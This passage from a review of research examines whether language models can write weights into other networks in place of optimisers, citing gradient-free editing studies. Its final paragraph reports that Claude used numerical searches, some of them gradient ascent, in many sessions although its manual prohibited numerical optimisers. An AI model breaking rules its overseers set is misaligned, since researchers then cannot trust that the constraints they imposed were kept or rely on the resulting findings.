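One later study does give models abilities they lacked. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write 20-digit multiplication into two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Claude could run the models only on numbers of up to six digits, but the edited models still scored 100% on the longer numbers in the test. A LoRA trained with the same budget scored at most 2.1%. The unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B can't do this multiplication even when it reasons step by step.

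Claude did this by adding new attention heads and neurons (over 6,000 neurons in one example), and it left the original weights alone in nearly every session. The new parts switch on only for the relevant kind of prompt. This is closer to adding a separate mechanism for arithmetic than to repairing the model's own. Claude also had a manual, built up in earlier sessions, that described a working design for multiplication.

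The manual gave no design for two logic tasks, so Claude had to invent one. Seven of the ten sessions on Qwen2.5-1.5B produced a working module, and those modules scored 100%. The other three reached the 12-hour limit. Five of all 50 sessions in this stage ended without a module, so outcomes varied much less than in the attempts to improve existing weights. An editor has a definite target when a task has a known exact procedure, but not when the goal is to make a model better at mathematics.

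### Will language models replace optimisers?

The later runs support part of Takehi and colleagues' prediction that language models will soon replace optimisers such as Adam and Muon. Several language models can now find a fault in a network, change the weights and test the result without human help, and Fan and colleagues show that an open model can do this to itself. For exact procedures such as multiplication, writing the weights even worked better than the training method it was compared with.

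Optimisers mostly build broad knowledge and skill from large amounts of data, and none of these runs did that. Once a model was finishing its answers, editing its existing weights raised its score by a few points at most. The contrast is clearest in the Arabic handwriting runs, since ordinary training on similar data does teach small models to read Arabic, according to *Edits Without Abilities*.

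All of these studies appeared within weeks of the prediction, so they can't show what stronger editors will manage, but they give a reason to doubt that such editors would give up optimisers. The researchers banned gradients to see what models could do without them, and an engineer with a practical goal would have no reason to do the same. Rivadeneira Quintero found that Claude used small numerical searches to set some design constants in 21 of 55 sessions, including a form of gradient ascent in 13, although its manual prohibited numerical optimisers on the weights. A capable model that is free to choose its tools will probably write some weights itself and train the rest.
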